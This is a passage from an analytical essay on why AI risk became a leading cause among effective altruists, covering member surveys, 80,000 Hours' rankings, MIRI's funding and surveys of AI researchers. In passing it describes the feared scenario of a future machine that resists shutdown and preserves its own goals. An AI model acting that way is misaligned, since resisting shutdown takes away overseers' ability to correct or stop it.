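Drop-out is a more serious worry. An effective altruist who disliked the growing interest in AI might have left the movement and never seen the 2017 survey. This certainly happened to some extent. In the 2019 survey, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in effective altruism. But drop-out would have to be very uneven to explain the whole result. If equal numbers had moved towards AI and away from it, those who moved towards it would have had to be about five times as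 likely to answer again. It seems more plausible that many of the people who stayed changed their minds.

However, the 36 changed their views between late 2015 and 2017, when the Open Philanthropy Project adopted the cause, 80,000 Hours ranked it first, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI. Anyone whom *Superintelligence* had persuaded in 2014 would already have rated AI highly in the first of the two surveys, and so would not be among the 36.

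### Newer members were less interested in AI

Hurford and Barnett found that in 2017, members who had heard of effective altruism by 2013 were split about evenly on whether AI was a top or near-top cause. Support was lower among those who joined from 2014 onwards, who were also much more likely to rate poverty highly. If the book and the conference had brought in a wave of people worried about AI, these later members should have favoured the cause more than earlier members did.

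One possible reason, suggested by Hurford and Barnett, is that newcomers arrive with an interest in poverty and take more interest in AI risk as they learn more about the movement's other causes. The changes among the 184 people fit this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that early members differed from those who joined later. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, which covered 2,455 effective altruists, reported that users of LessWrong and of the movement's own online forum were more likely than others to put AI first. Newer members were less likely to use either site. Once the analysts accounted for this and other differences, the year in which people first heard of effective altruism made little difference to their preferences. They advised treating this result as tentative, because their models explained at most 17% of the variation in which causes people chose.

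People leaving effective altruism could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 100 people joined in 2012 and 30 of them cared about AI. If 40 of the other 70 lost interest and left over the next five years, half of the remaining 60 would care about AI. Among people who joined in 2016 with the same mix of views, the share would still be close to 30%.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the surveys cannot separate them. The book and the conference probably changed the movement mainly by influencing people who were already effective altruists, or the organisations that advised newcomers and gave out money, rather than by recruiting people who were worried about AI. However, newcomers in the 2015 survey were less keen on poverty as a cause than longer-standing members, the reverse of the pattern in 2017. The people who arrived around the time of the conference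 may therefore have differed from those who came just after them, though Hurford and Barnett gave no separate figures for their views on AI.

The way the survey divided up the causes does not fully explain poverty's lead. The 2017 list had one entry for poverty but separate entries for AI and for other work on the far future, which could have split the vote. But at most 387 people gave either of those two entries top priority, compared with 601 for poverty. In 2018 Rethink Priorities combined AI with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and poverty was still ahead.

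Some groups gave AI a higher priority than others. In 2017, 63% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top cause, compared with 45% elsewhere. In 2018, 23% of men and 9% of women put it first. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours rated AI higher and poverty lower than others did. The coaching may have persuaded them, or it may have attracted people who already wanted to work on AI.

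### How 80,000 Hours changed its ranking

80,000 Hours had an influence on the movement that few members had, because people asked it what to do with their lives. In January 2014, its *Which cause is most effective?* scored a list of causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness" (neglectedness). The two leading causes were research into priorities and promoting effective altruism itself. Global catastrophic risks, listed as a single cause, scored 4 for importance, 5 for uncrowdedness and only 2 for tractability. Global health scored 2, 3 and 5, so the two were almost level, with totals of 11 for catastrophic risks and 10 for global health. 80,000 Hours also told readers not to take the order too seriously.

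Two years later, AI risk had its own entry in the ranking and came first of ten, while health in developing countries came last. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that 80,000 Hours considered AI over a thousand times more promising. On the new logarithmic scale, every two points represented a factor of ten, so a gap of six points meant a factor of a thousand.

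Part of this gap comes from the method. The scores are logarithmic, so adding them multiplies the underlying quantities, and small errors grow quickly. If someone scored AI one point too high on each of importance, neglectedness and tractability, AI would look about 32 times as promising as it should. 80,000 Hours offered a quiz that let readers change the assumptions and see the effect. But catastrophic risks had earlier been roughly equal to global health, and a change of scale alone would not have put one of them far ahead of it.

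In the same year, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes and could bring new existential risks, according to its article *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. It confirmed the date of the new ranking in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), but didn't explain what had changed its mind in 2016. The timing is consistent with influence from the book and the conference, but equally consistent with 80,000 Hours following the Open Philanthropy Project or responding to the same progress in AI that had impressed Karnofsky.

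When 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first, at most about one in ten effective altruists had done the same in the latest survey.

### The first handbook

The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford published the movement's first handbook in April 2015, nine months after *Superintelligence* and three months after the Puerto Rico conference. *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (Carey, 2015) reflected little of the excitement about AI risk. Most of its 24 short chapters were about poverty, charities, careers and the ethics of giving. In their introduction, the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill listed extreme poverty, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and the risk of war among the world's pressing problems, but did not mention AI. They advised newcomers to start with a regular donation to one of GiveWell's recommended charities.

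One chapter argued that preventing human extinction might be the most important cause, and the book also included Muehlhauser's essay on the movement's four focus areas. But the only chapter devoted to AI was MIRI's, the second to last in the book. In it, Muehlhauser argued that research on safe AI was tractable, urgent and uncrowded, with perhaps fewer than five people in the world working on it full-time. He wrote that no other future development had more potential for good or harm, and cited *Superintelligence* in a footnote to support this. MIRI could now rely on Bostrom's book for some of the arguments it once had to make in scattered essays.

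The handbook shows the movement as it was slightly earlier, because many of the chapters were reprints. Still, its editor could have added a chapter on the Puerto Rico conference or moved AI closer to the front, but did neither. Effective altruists gave AI more prominence that August, when Musk spoke at the Effective Altruism Global conference.

80,000 Hours also had a chapter, which does not mention AI. It describes a small organisation that received about 30 coaching requests a month and aimed to speak to a third of the applicants. Its director, Ben Todd, wrote that he was unsure which work would matter most. He thought one advantage of 80,000 Hours was that it could direct people to whichever causes turned out to be best. A year later, that flexibility made it easy for the organisation to start directing people towards AI.

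### MIRI's staff and donors

The clearest dated statement that the book and the conference changed an organisation's plans comes from MIRI, which was already convinced of the risk. In MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI had noticed more interest in AI safety during 2014 and planned to enlarge its research team. The response to *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference then "fueled" further interest, which suggested that MIRI could grow faster.

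Soares wrote in July 2015 that MIRI had expected the conference to create momentum and had begun "gearing up for growth" straight afterwards. It organised six summer workshops and a three-week programme for computer scientists and mathematicians. These events led directly to two job offers, and one of the recipients, Scott Garrabrant, joined in December. MIRI hired three other researchers that year, and since Soares no longer did research, the research team grew from three people to six. At the start of 2016, MIRI wanted a team of about ten and estimated that it would need close to $2 million a year to pay for them, according to its *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016).

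When MIRI (2015) asked effective altruists for donations that summer, it cited the conference and the open letter as reasons the moment was critical. In its winter appeal, MIRI called the conference the "big news" of early 2015. These appeals show that MIRI expected news of the conference to move its donors.

In the handbook, Muehlhauser had cited the tiny number of researchers as a reason to give to MIRI. By the summer, MIRI was celebrating the arrival of newcomers, who somewhat weakened that argument by making the subject less neglected. In its winter appeal, MIRI dealt with this by describing itself as the only organisation that specialised in long-term technical research on AI safety.

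Contributions reached $1,584,109 in 2015, up 28% or about $347,000. The sources of the money reveal more than the total:

| Change in MIRI's funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Single gift from an anonymous new donor | $219,000 |
| Grants from FLI | $166,943 |
| Money through two effective altruist fundraising groups | At least $137,023 |
| Peter Thiel's support | Ended in 2015 |
| Jed McCaleb's earlier gift, not repeated | $104,822 in 2014 |

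The FLI grants made up nearly half of the increase, and they would not have existed without the conference and Musk's donation. Without those grants and the anonymous gift, MIRI's contributions would have fallen slightly. The loss of donations from Thiel and McCaleb could explain that fall without any loss of interest among ordinary donors. MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser brought in $632,011, the most it had ever raised in one campaign.

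The growth did not continue at this pace. The following year's fundraiser had a target of $750,000 but raised $589,248 from 251 donors, though MIRI made up the difference by late December. Not everyone who adopted the cause admired MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Effective altruists could now take AI risk seriously without relying on MIRI, which had been much harder in 2012.

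### AI risk's standing today

Support for AI risk has risen steadily since 2015. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that about 70% of roughly 1,850 respondents rated it a top or near-top priority, up from about 45% in 2017. About 70% also rated global health and poverty that highly, but slightly more respondents put AI risk first (35%) than global health and poverty (30%). Support for animal welfare has also risen steadily, while support for several other causes, including climate change and mental health, peaked around 2020 and then fell.

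These averages come from different people each time, so they reflect both members changing their minds and people joining or leaving. The most committed members still favour AI more than others do. When Pedersen and Moss asked people to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 39% to causes concerned with the long-term future, including AI, and 30% to those that help people now. Less engaged respondents gave 30% to the long-term causes and 46% to those that help people now. Judging the movement by its most active members would therefore overstate how united it is on AI.

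Respondents to the survey who thought effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics tended to give AI a lower priority, which echoes Karnofsky's worry in 2012 about the lack of expert endorsements. Most respondents leaned slightly against such deference. The 2024 survey still appears to be the latest. A reader commenting on Ballan's summary of its results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

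80,000 Hours has given AI risk a much higher priority than the average member has. On 20 March 2025, it announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have guessed five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and customs became fixed. Neither reason depends on *Superintelligence* or the Puerto Rico conference.

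Under the new policy, 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but planned to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, and it set a higher bar for listing jobs unrelated to AGI. It would still cover biological weapons where AI made them more dangerous. In a later review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had also started a video programme and resumed headhunting.

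AI risk is far less neglected than it was. Soares wrote that fewer than five people were working full-time on the value alignment problem in the summer of 2014. 80,000 Hours now estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, though its definition is probably broader than his. It argues that this is still very few for such an important problem, and that many other risks from AI have only tens of people working on them.

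80,000 Hours called its new direction a bet that might not pay off. It acknowledged that some people would disagree about how soon AGI might arrive, or would think it had been more useful when it covered many causes. It also accepted that withdrawing from other causes would leave them more neglected, and encouraged people to start new organisations to give career advice in areas such as biosecurity and nuclear security.

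## Was the outside attention good evidence that the risk was real?

The attention of 2014 and 2015 was fairly good evidence that AI researchers had no decisive objection to the case for AI risk, but much weaker evidence that the case was correct. Most effective altruists could not judge for themselves whether a future machine would resist shutdown, so they relied partly on other people's word. The value of such testimony depends on whether the people giving it would have noticed a mistake in the argument and said so.

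### Two explanations for the silence

Before 2014, AI researchers might have been silent about the risk because they had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish, as Karnofsky once believed, or because they had never considered it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the reception of *Superintelligence* could move someone from one explanation towards the other. Suppose a donor is 80% confident that hidden counterarguments exist. A prominent book then sets out the case for AI risk, and the donor sees no compelling rebuttal. Say the probability of this is 0.1 if the counterarguments exist, because somebody would probably have produced them by now. Say it is 0.6 if they don't exist, because researchers who met the argument for the first time might still have found a good reply. By Bayes' rule, the donor's confidence in hidden counterarguments becomes

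(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

The donor's probability that someone is holding back a counterargument therefore falls from 80% to 40%. This removes much of an objection, but it does not by itself establish the risk. Suppose the donor gives AI risk a 2% chance of being serious if such a counterargument exists and a 30% chance if none does. The overall chance rises from 7.6% to 18.8%. But even if the donor became certain that nobody was holding back a counterargument, the chance would stop at 30%, and that figure has to come from the arguments about AI themselves.

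The result is sensitive to the 0.1 probability of seeing no compelling rebuttal when counterarguments exist. Busy researchers may ignore a bad argument in a philosopher's book even if they could easily refute it. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the donor's confidence that counterarguments exist falls only from 80% to 73%. Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers, but after they spoke, journalists asked researchers to respond. This made indifference a less plausible explanation for the lack of a compelling rebuttal.

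A more awkward problem is that the donor turned to experts because the subject was hard to judge, but still has to decide which rebuttals are compelling. Ernest Davis, Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng all raised objections. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unconvincing, but someone who found them stronger would have had less reason to change their mind. Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work so early was especially hard to dismiss.

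### How much each endorsement was worth

Suppose a single endorsement doubles the odds that AI risk is serious. Ten independent endorsements would then multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising a 1% chance to about 91%. But if all ten people are repeating one book's argument, their endorsements together may do little more than double the odds, raising the chance to only about 2%.

The endorsements of 2014 and 2015 were partly independent of Bostrom's book. Musk and Altman both recommended it, and Gates said he agreed with Musk. But Hawking and Russell had published their warning before the book came out.

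Endorsements that share a source can still be evidence. Two mathematicians who separately check the same proof provide two pieces of evidence, because either could have found an error. Russell was in a position to find errors in Bostrom's account of how AI systems pursue objectives. Hawking could say with authority that no law of physics rules out a machine better than a brain, but he was a well-read outsider on how engineers give machines their goals, and his fame brought him a larger audience without making him a better judge of that question.

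Many experts signed the open letter, but its wording was so mild that sceptics could sign it too. If nine in ten believers and eight in ten sceptics would have signed, a signature raises the odds that the signer believed the risk was real by only an eighth.

FLI also chose whom to invite to Puerto Rico, and people who accept an invitation to discuss a danger tend to be more worried about it than their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom measured a difference of this kind in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups how likely the long-run result was to be an existential catastrophe if machines eventually did most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

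| Group | Replies | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |

On average, the people at the general AI conferences gave a figure three times as high as the most-cited authors did. Many of those participants also knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences.

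A more recent example is a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the typical audience member arrived believing the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the questions were worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime. Nobody published comparable estimates from Puerto Rico, so the size of the self-selection effect there is unknown.

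Müller and Bostrom's poll was also better evidence than the conference on what had worried Karnofsky. Muehlhauser cited this survey against Etzioni on the timing of human-level AI, and its respondents answered before *Superintelligence* was published. If the most-cited researchers had all known of a decisive counterargument, they would probably not have given existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. But there were only 29 of them, and the average would be the same if three had answered 77% and the other 26 had answered zero.

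Some researchers had been worried for much longer. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Asked about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". So researchers held a range of views before 2014 that they didn't discuss publicly but that a survey could have revealed.

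### Should the arguments have been enough?

Many people around MIRI thought that Karnofsky should have judged their arguments on the merits years earlier. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he recalled that they accused him of relying on an "absurdity heuristic", an emotional resistance to ideas that sound wacky. They had a point, because *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI. Hawking's agreement didn't change how an AI would behave, so if the case deserved serious attention in 2014, it had also deserved it in 2012.

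Karnofsky replied that he had thought hard about whether he was making this mistake. He had suspected that people with few practical achievements were missing subtle objections that experience would have taught them to notice. He tried their arguments on friends, who typically found them crazy but hard to refute.

Karnofsky's caution is reasonable as a general policy. Clever people can produce an argument for almost anything, and an outsider who accepts every argument they can't refute will end up following whoever argues best. Checking with experts guards against this, but only if the experts have examined the argument. Karnofsky's mistake was to infer their opinion from their silence when he could have asked them. GiveWell's staff did ask three prominent researchers in early 2014, and they didn't need Bostrom's book to do so.

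He wrote that new observations had gradually changed his mind, and he did not think he had simply been stubborn or failed to follow the logic. This is a fair defence of his conclusion in 2012, but a weaker defence of waiting until 2014 to make the calls.

### Did funders and organisers manufacture the concern?

Some critics think that people already committed to the cause largely created the appearance of expert concern. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton CITP give the most detailed account of how this could happen. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

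They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about AI's effect on humanity's future. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading the community's papers on making them safer. Every source shares the same premises, though each step seems like independent learning. People like this student go on to write papers and advise governments, and outsiders may mistake their agreement for a consensus among independent experts. Notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, more bluntly describe a community propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

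The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are harsher, tracing the race to build general AI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism, and ultimately to twentieth-century eugenics. On their account, those who warn about superintelligence and those trying to build it have much the same ideas about the future. Musk and Altman fit this description, since they warned about the technology and then set up OpenAI to develop it.

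Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to these causes in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. But the events of 2015 fit their pattern too. Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI picked the guests, published the letter and then handed out Musk's money. Much the same group organised the conference, the letter and the grants, so they were not three independent signs of expert concern.

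This is a strong reason to give little weight to the amount of attention, but it is a poor reason to think the danger is imaginary. If the parents of children with a rare disease paid for a conference, invited sympathetic doctors and funded their research, an outsider would learn almost nothing from the conference about how dangerous the disease was. The disease would still be just as dangerous as if someone else had organised the conference.

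The worry also predates the funders. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machine dominance was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines became more capable. Michie's poll came roughly three decades before FHI opened.

The theory also doesn't explain the evidence that mattered most to Karnofsky, which was the lack of a decisive rebuttal from critics. Organisers can fill a room with people who agree with them, but FLI could not stop Brooks or Etzioni from publishing such a rebuttal, and both wrote for large audiences.

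These replies don't answer a milder criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, which freed them from its baggage but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people who don't share your premises. This weakens Karnofsky's later view that the people at FHI and MIRI, who had thought longest about the problem, were the best available authorities on it.

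### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers who answer have not volunteered to support a cause. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied, a response rate of 21%. Katja Grace, the lead author, had criticised Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff. She and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, for which they invited authors from six publications and conferences.

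| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers who replied | 352 | 2,778 |
| Median chance that human-level AI leads to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving Russell's alignment problem one of the two highest ratings for importance | 39% | 54% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 48% | 70% |

In 2016 Grace and colleagues showed researchers an extract from Russell's Edge.org argument about machines with the wrong objectives. Only 11% said it did not describe a real problem, and another 19% said the problem was not important. If the field had known of a strong counterargument, far more should have chosen those answers. The result supports the view that researchers had neglected the matter, and is better evidence for it than any of the famous endorsements. But the survey came 16 months after the open letter,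 so the publicity may have influenced some answers.

About 63% of the same researchers considered the problem less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field, and only 8% considered it more valuable. Ng had taken a similar position. By 2023 more researchers thought the problem was important, but they still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. The endorsements were therefore a better guide for donors to how important researchers thought the problem was than to how tractable they thought it was.

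The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, which is far below Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe by default but much too high to suggest that the field had a refutation. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, people who favoured deferring to mainstream experts tended to rank AI risk lower, even though most of those experts wanted more safety research.

### Can the surveys be trusted?

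The critics' suspicion applies to the surveys too. FHI, FLI and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the 2016 survey, and the researchers thanked Bostrom in the acknowledgements for inspiring the work. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics connect the later surveys to effective altruism and think the movement's interest in speculative dangers distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

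In October 2025, Grace answered several complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. This is not very reassuring, because researchers who already agree with a funder can lean the same way without any incentive. Her points about the survey's design are more persuasive.

Worried people may have been keener to take part in the 2023 survey, but they did not produce the headline median of 5%. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines more intelligent than people gave the same median. The invitation also described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

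That leaves the 85% of invited researchers who never replied. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of them didn't reply because of their opinions, though she thinks even this unlikely. Suppose the 10% figure is right, that all these people would have put the risk at zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble those who replied. The objectors would then make up 8.5% of everyone invited, and the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5% according to AI Impacts.

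The bigger weakness is that researchers are not good at this kind of forecasting. In 2023 their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. That is a 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. So although the 5% is good evidence that researchers do not dismiss the danger, it is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

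### Newer evidence

Estimates of the risk still depend heavily on which experts are asked. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a 2022 tournament that brought specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The specialists' estimate may be higher because they know more about these dangers, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to specialise in it.

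Experts' estimates also depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected forecasts of an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population over a five-year period. The median AI expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

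Experts do not agree on which danger is most pressing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts each chose the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%, and dangerous capabilities in AI systems and disinformation with 22% each. These answers concern a five-year period, so they don't measure belief in Bostrom's longer-term scenario, but they show that experts who are worried about AI can have very different dangers in mind.

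Some individual warnings have become much stronger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano helped develop a standard method for training language models, so he has the technical knowledge that Hawking lacked. But he also attended the Puerto Rico conference and received one of FLI's first grants, so Ahmed and colleagues could reasonably place him inside the community they describe.

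Concern has also spread well beyond that community. In 2023, 35% of the researchers who answered Grace's survey said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the two results do not measure the change exactly. The researchers surveyed in 2026 were also judging systems that nobody had seen in 2015. Their alarm is therefore better evidence about the danger than the open letter was, but poor evidence of what its signatories believed.

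## Would AI risk have risen among effective altruists anyway?

Effective altruists would probably have made AI risk a major cause without *Superintelligence* or the Puerto Rico conference, but the Open Philanthropy Project might have taken several more years to do so. AI was improving quickly, some of the movement's founders already gave great weight to the distant future, and GiveWell's staff had moved to San Francisco, where they met more people who worked in AI. Each explanation predicts that different people changed their minds at different times.

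| Explanation | When minds should have changed | Who should have changed first |
|---|---|---|
| The book and the conference | Mid-2014 to early 2015 | People waiting to see how experts would respond |
| Progress in AI | After major advances | People who followed the technology |
| Earlier concern for the far future | Before 2014, with no jump afterwards | The movement's philosophers |
| Friends and colleagues | After a move or a new job | People who lived or worked with believers |

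### Progress in AI

In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers took up deep learning as a result. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one.

Ough writes that Bostrom and his colleagues at FHI gave AI more time as the "AI winter" eased in the early 2010s. But their turn towards AI began before the breakthrough in Toronto. Sandberg dates it to around FHI's January 2011 conference, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. Bostrom had been thinking about AI for much longer. In a 1997 paper, he predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024.

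AlphaGo's victory came too late to explain the Open Philanthropy Project's change of mind, because the project had already made AI risk a joint top priority in September 2015. The victory could have influenced 80,000 Hours, which ranked AI first in 2016, and the effective altruists who rated AI more highly in 2017 than in 2015. The purchase of DeepMind fits the project's timing better, since GiveWell began investigating AI risk in the month of the purchase. But Karnofsky did not list the purchase among his reasons, and he treated deep learning as a secondary reason.

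James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* warned about superintelligent machines in October 2013, nine months before *Superintelligence* came out, but drew much less attention. AI did not improve enough in those nine months to explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because Google bought DeepMind between the two books' publication and Barrat was a documentary film-maker, while Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher. Still, it suggests that AI progress alone did not determine when people started to pay attention.

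Progress in AI made the book and the conference more persuasive. Musk had invested in DeepMind partly to watch what it was doing, and the open letter cited AI's steady progress as a reason for the research it requested. If the field had been stagnant in 2014, Bostrom would probably have had fewer readers, and FLI would have had trouble attracting prominent researchers to the conference.

Continued AI progress also persuaded people whom the events of 2014 and 2015 had not, such as Alexander Berger. By the 2020s, an effective altruist could become worried about AI just by using it. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a recent essay on the movement's future, describes AI progress as much faster than most people anticipated, and AI safety as a field with its own momentum.

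### Earlier commitments to the far future

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered what a utilitarian should do if humanity could one day spread through space. As Sandberg summarises it, the vast resources there seem to give a strong reason to hurry, but a catastrophe that stopped humanity from ever reaching them would be much worse than a delay. Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Starting a year late would lose a billionth of the value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. That reduction is therefore worth ten million years of delay.

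Several founders of effective altruism knew this line of thought before the movement had a name. Gleiberman (2023) traces these connections in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. Toby Ord thinks Bostrom introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. Ord was working at FHI when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. In 2007 Carl Shulman, now one of the movement's most influential thinkers, posted an agenda on a utilitarian web forum that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to the one effective altruists later adopted for the far future. Nick Beckstead was already writing about existential risk when he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, and in 2013 he completed his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

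These people already cared about the far future before the book and the conference, but that concern did not have to lead to AI. "Astronomical Waste" gives a reason to reduce any risk that could end humanity's prospects, so it applies just as well to engineered pandemics. The Open Philanthropy Project ranked biosecurity above AI until September 2015. Someone who accepted Bostrom's conclusion in 2003 still needed reasons to believe that AI was one of the largest risks and that people could do something about it.

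The argument also left some people unconvinced. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled that people he began meeting in 2007, such as Shulman and Michael Vassar, pointed him to Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk. Their arguments bothered him, and he gave "Astronomical Waste" as an example because it reached a very unusual conclusion in about five pages. If this argument had been enough to persuade him, he would have adopted the cause long before 2014.

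*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, revised until 2019) starts from the rapid progress in AI, then argues that a machine more intelligent than people would plausibly be better than they are at preserving itself and its goals. It concludes that anyone who cares about the far future should try to influence those goals early. The argument doesn't rely on Hawking or an open letter, so a determined effective altruist could have reached the same conclusion without them.

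### Did the movement hide its interest in AI?

Gleiberman goes further and argues that the rise was largely an illusion. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, observed the movement's online spaces for four years and analysed 4,836 posts, web pages and other documents, including some deleted ones recovered from web archives. Gleiberman concludes that effective altruists had one message for the public, about poverty, and another for committed members, about AI and existential risk.

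On this account, the same words served both purposes. A newcomer first learns that "impartiality" means caring as much about a child in a distant country as about one next door, and later that it also means caring as much about people who will live in a million years as about people alive today. A newcomer who has accepted the first idea, and trusts the people who taught it, will find the second easier to accept. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge".

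Some of the examples are uncomfortable for the movement. Beckstead gave interviews about fighting poverty while he was writing his dissertation on the far future. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising group, said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". MacAskill said on a 2022 podcast that his popular introduction, *Doing Good Better* (2015), differed significantly from the most accurate account of his and his colleagues' views, partly because of what his publisher wanted. Salon (2022) warned readers that the movement put great emphasis on marketing and "brand-management".

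However, the supposed secret was easy to find. Gleiberman describes it as "hidden in plain sight", and most of the evidence comes from public websites. In 2012 MacAskill wrote openly that new members often began with poverty or animal suffering and then found the arguments about existential risk convincing. Muehlhauser listed the far future among the movement's main areas in 2013, and Peter Singer discussed Bostrom's argument and MIRI in the last chapter of a popular book in 2015. But Singer treated these ideas as the more remote topics in a philosophical discussion, so a reader could easily have missed how seriously some of his allies took them.

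The ambiguity may also come from the idea itself. "Do the most good you can" leads to malaria nets if you think nobody can predictably influence the distant future, and to AI safety if you think somebody can. People could sincerely use the same slogan for both. Gleiberman accepts that effective altruists who work on the far future sincerely believe it is the best way to help others.

In 2022, while promoting a book on the subject, MacAskill gave a different history of his own views. He wrote that he had taken a long time to prioritise the far future, and that helping unknown future people had at first "left me cold". Gleiberman thinks this reinforced a misleading story, given what MacAskill had written in 2012. But MacAskill could have respected the argument for doing so, and even recommended it to others, for years before he made the far future his own priority.

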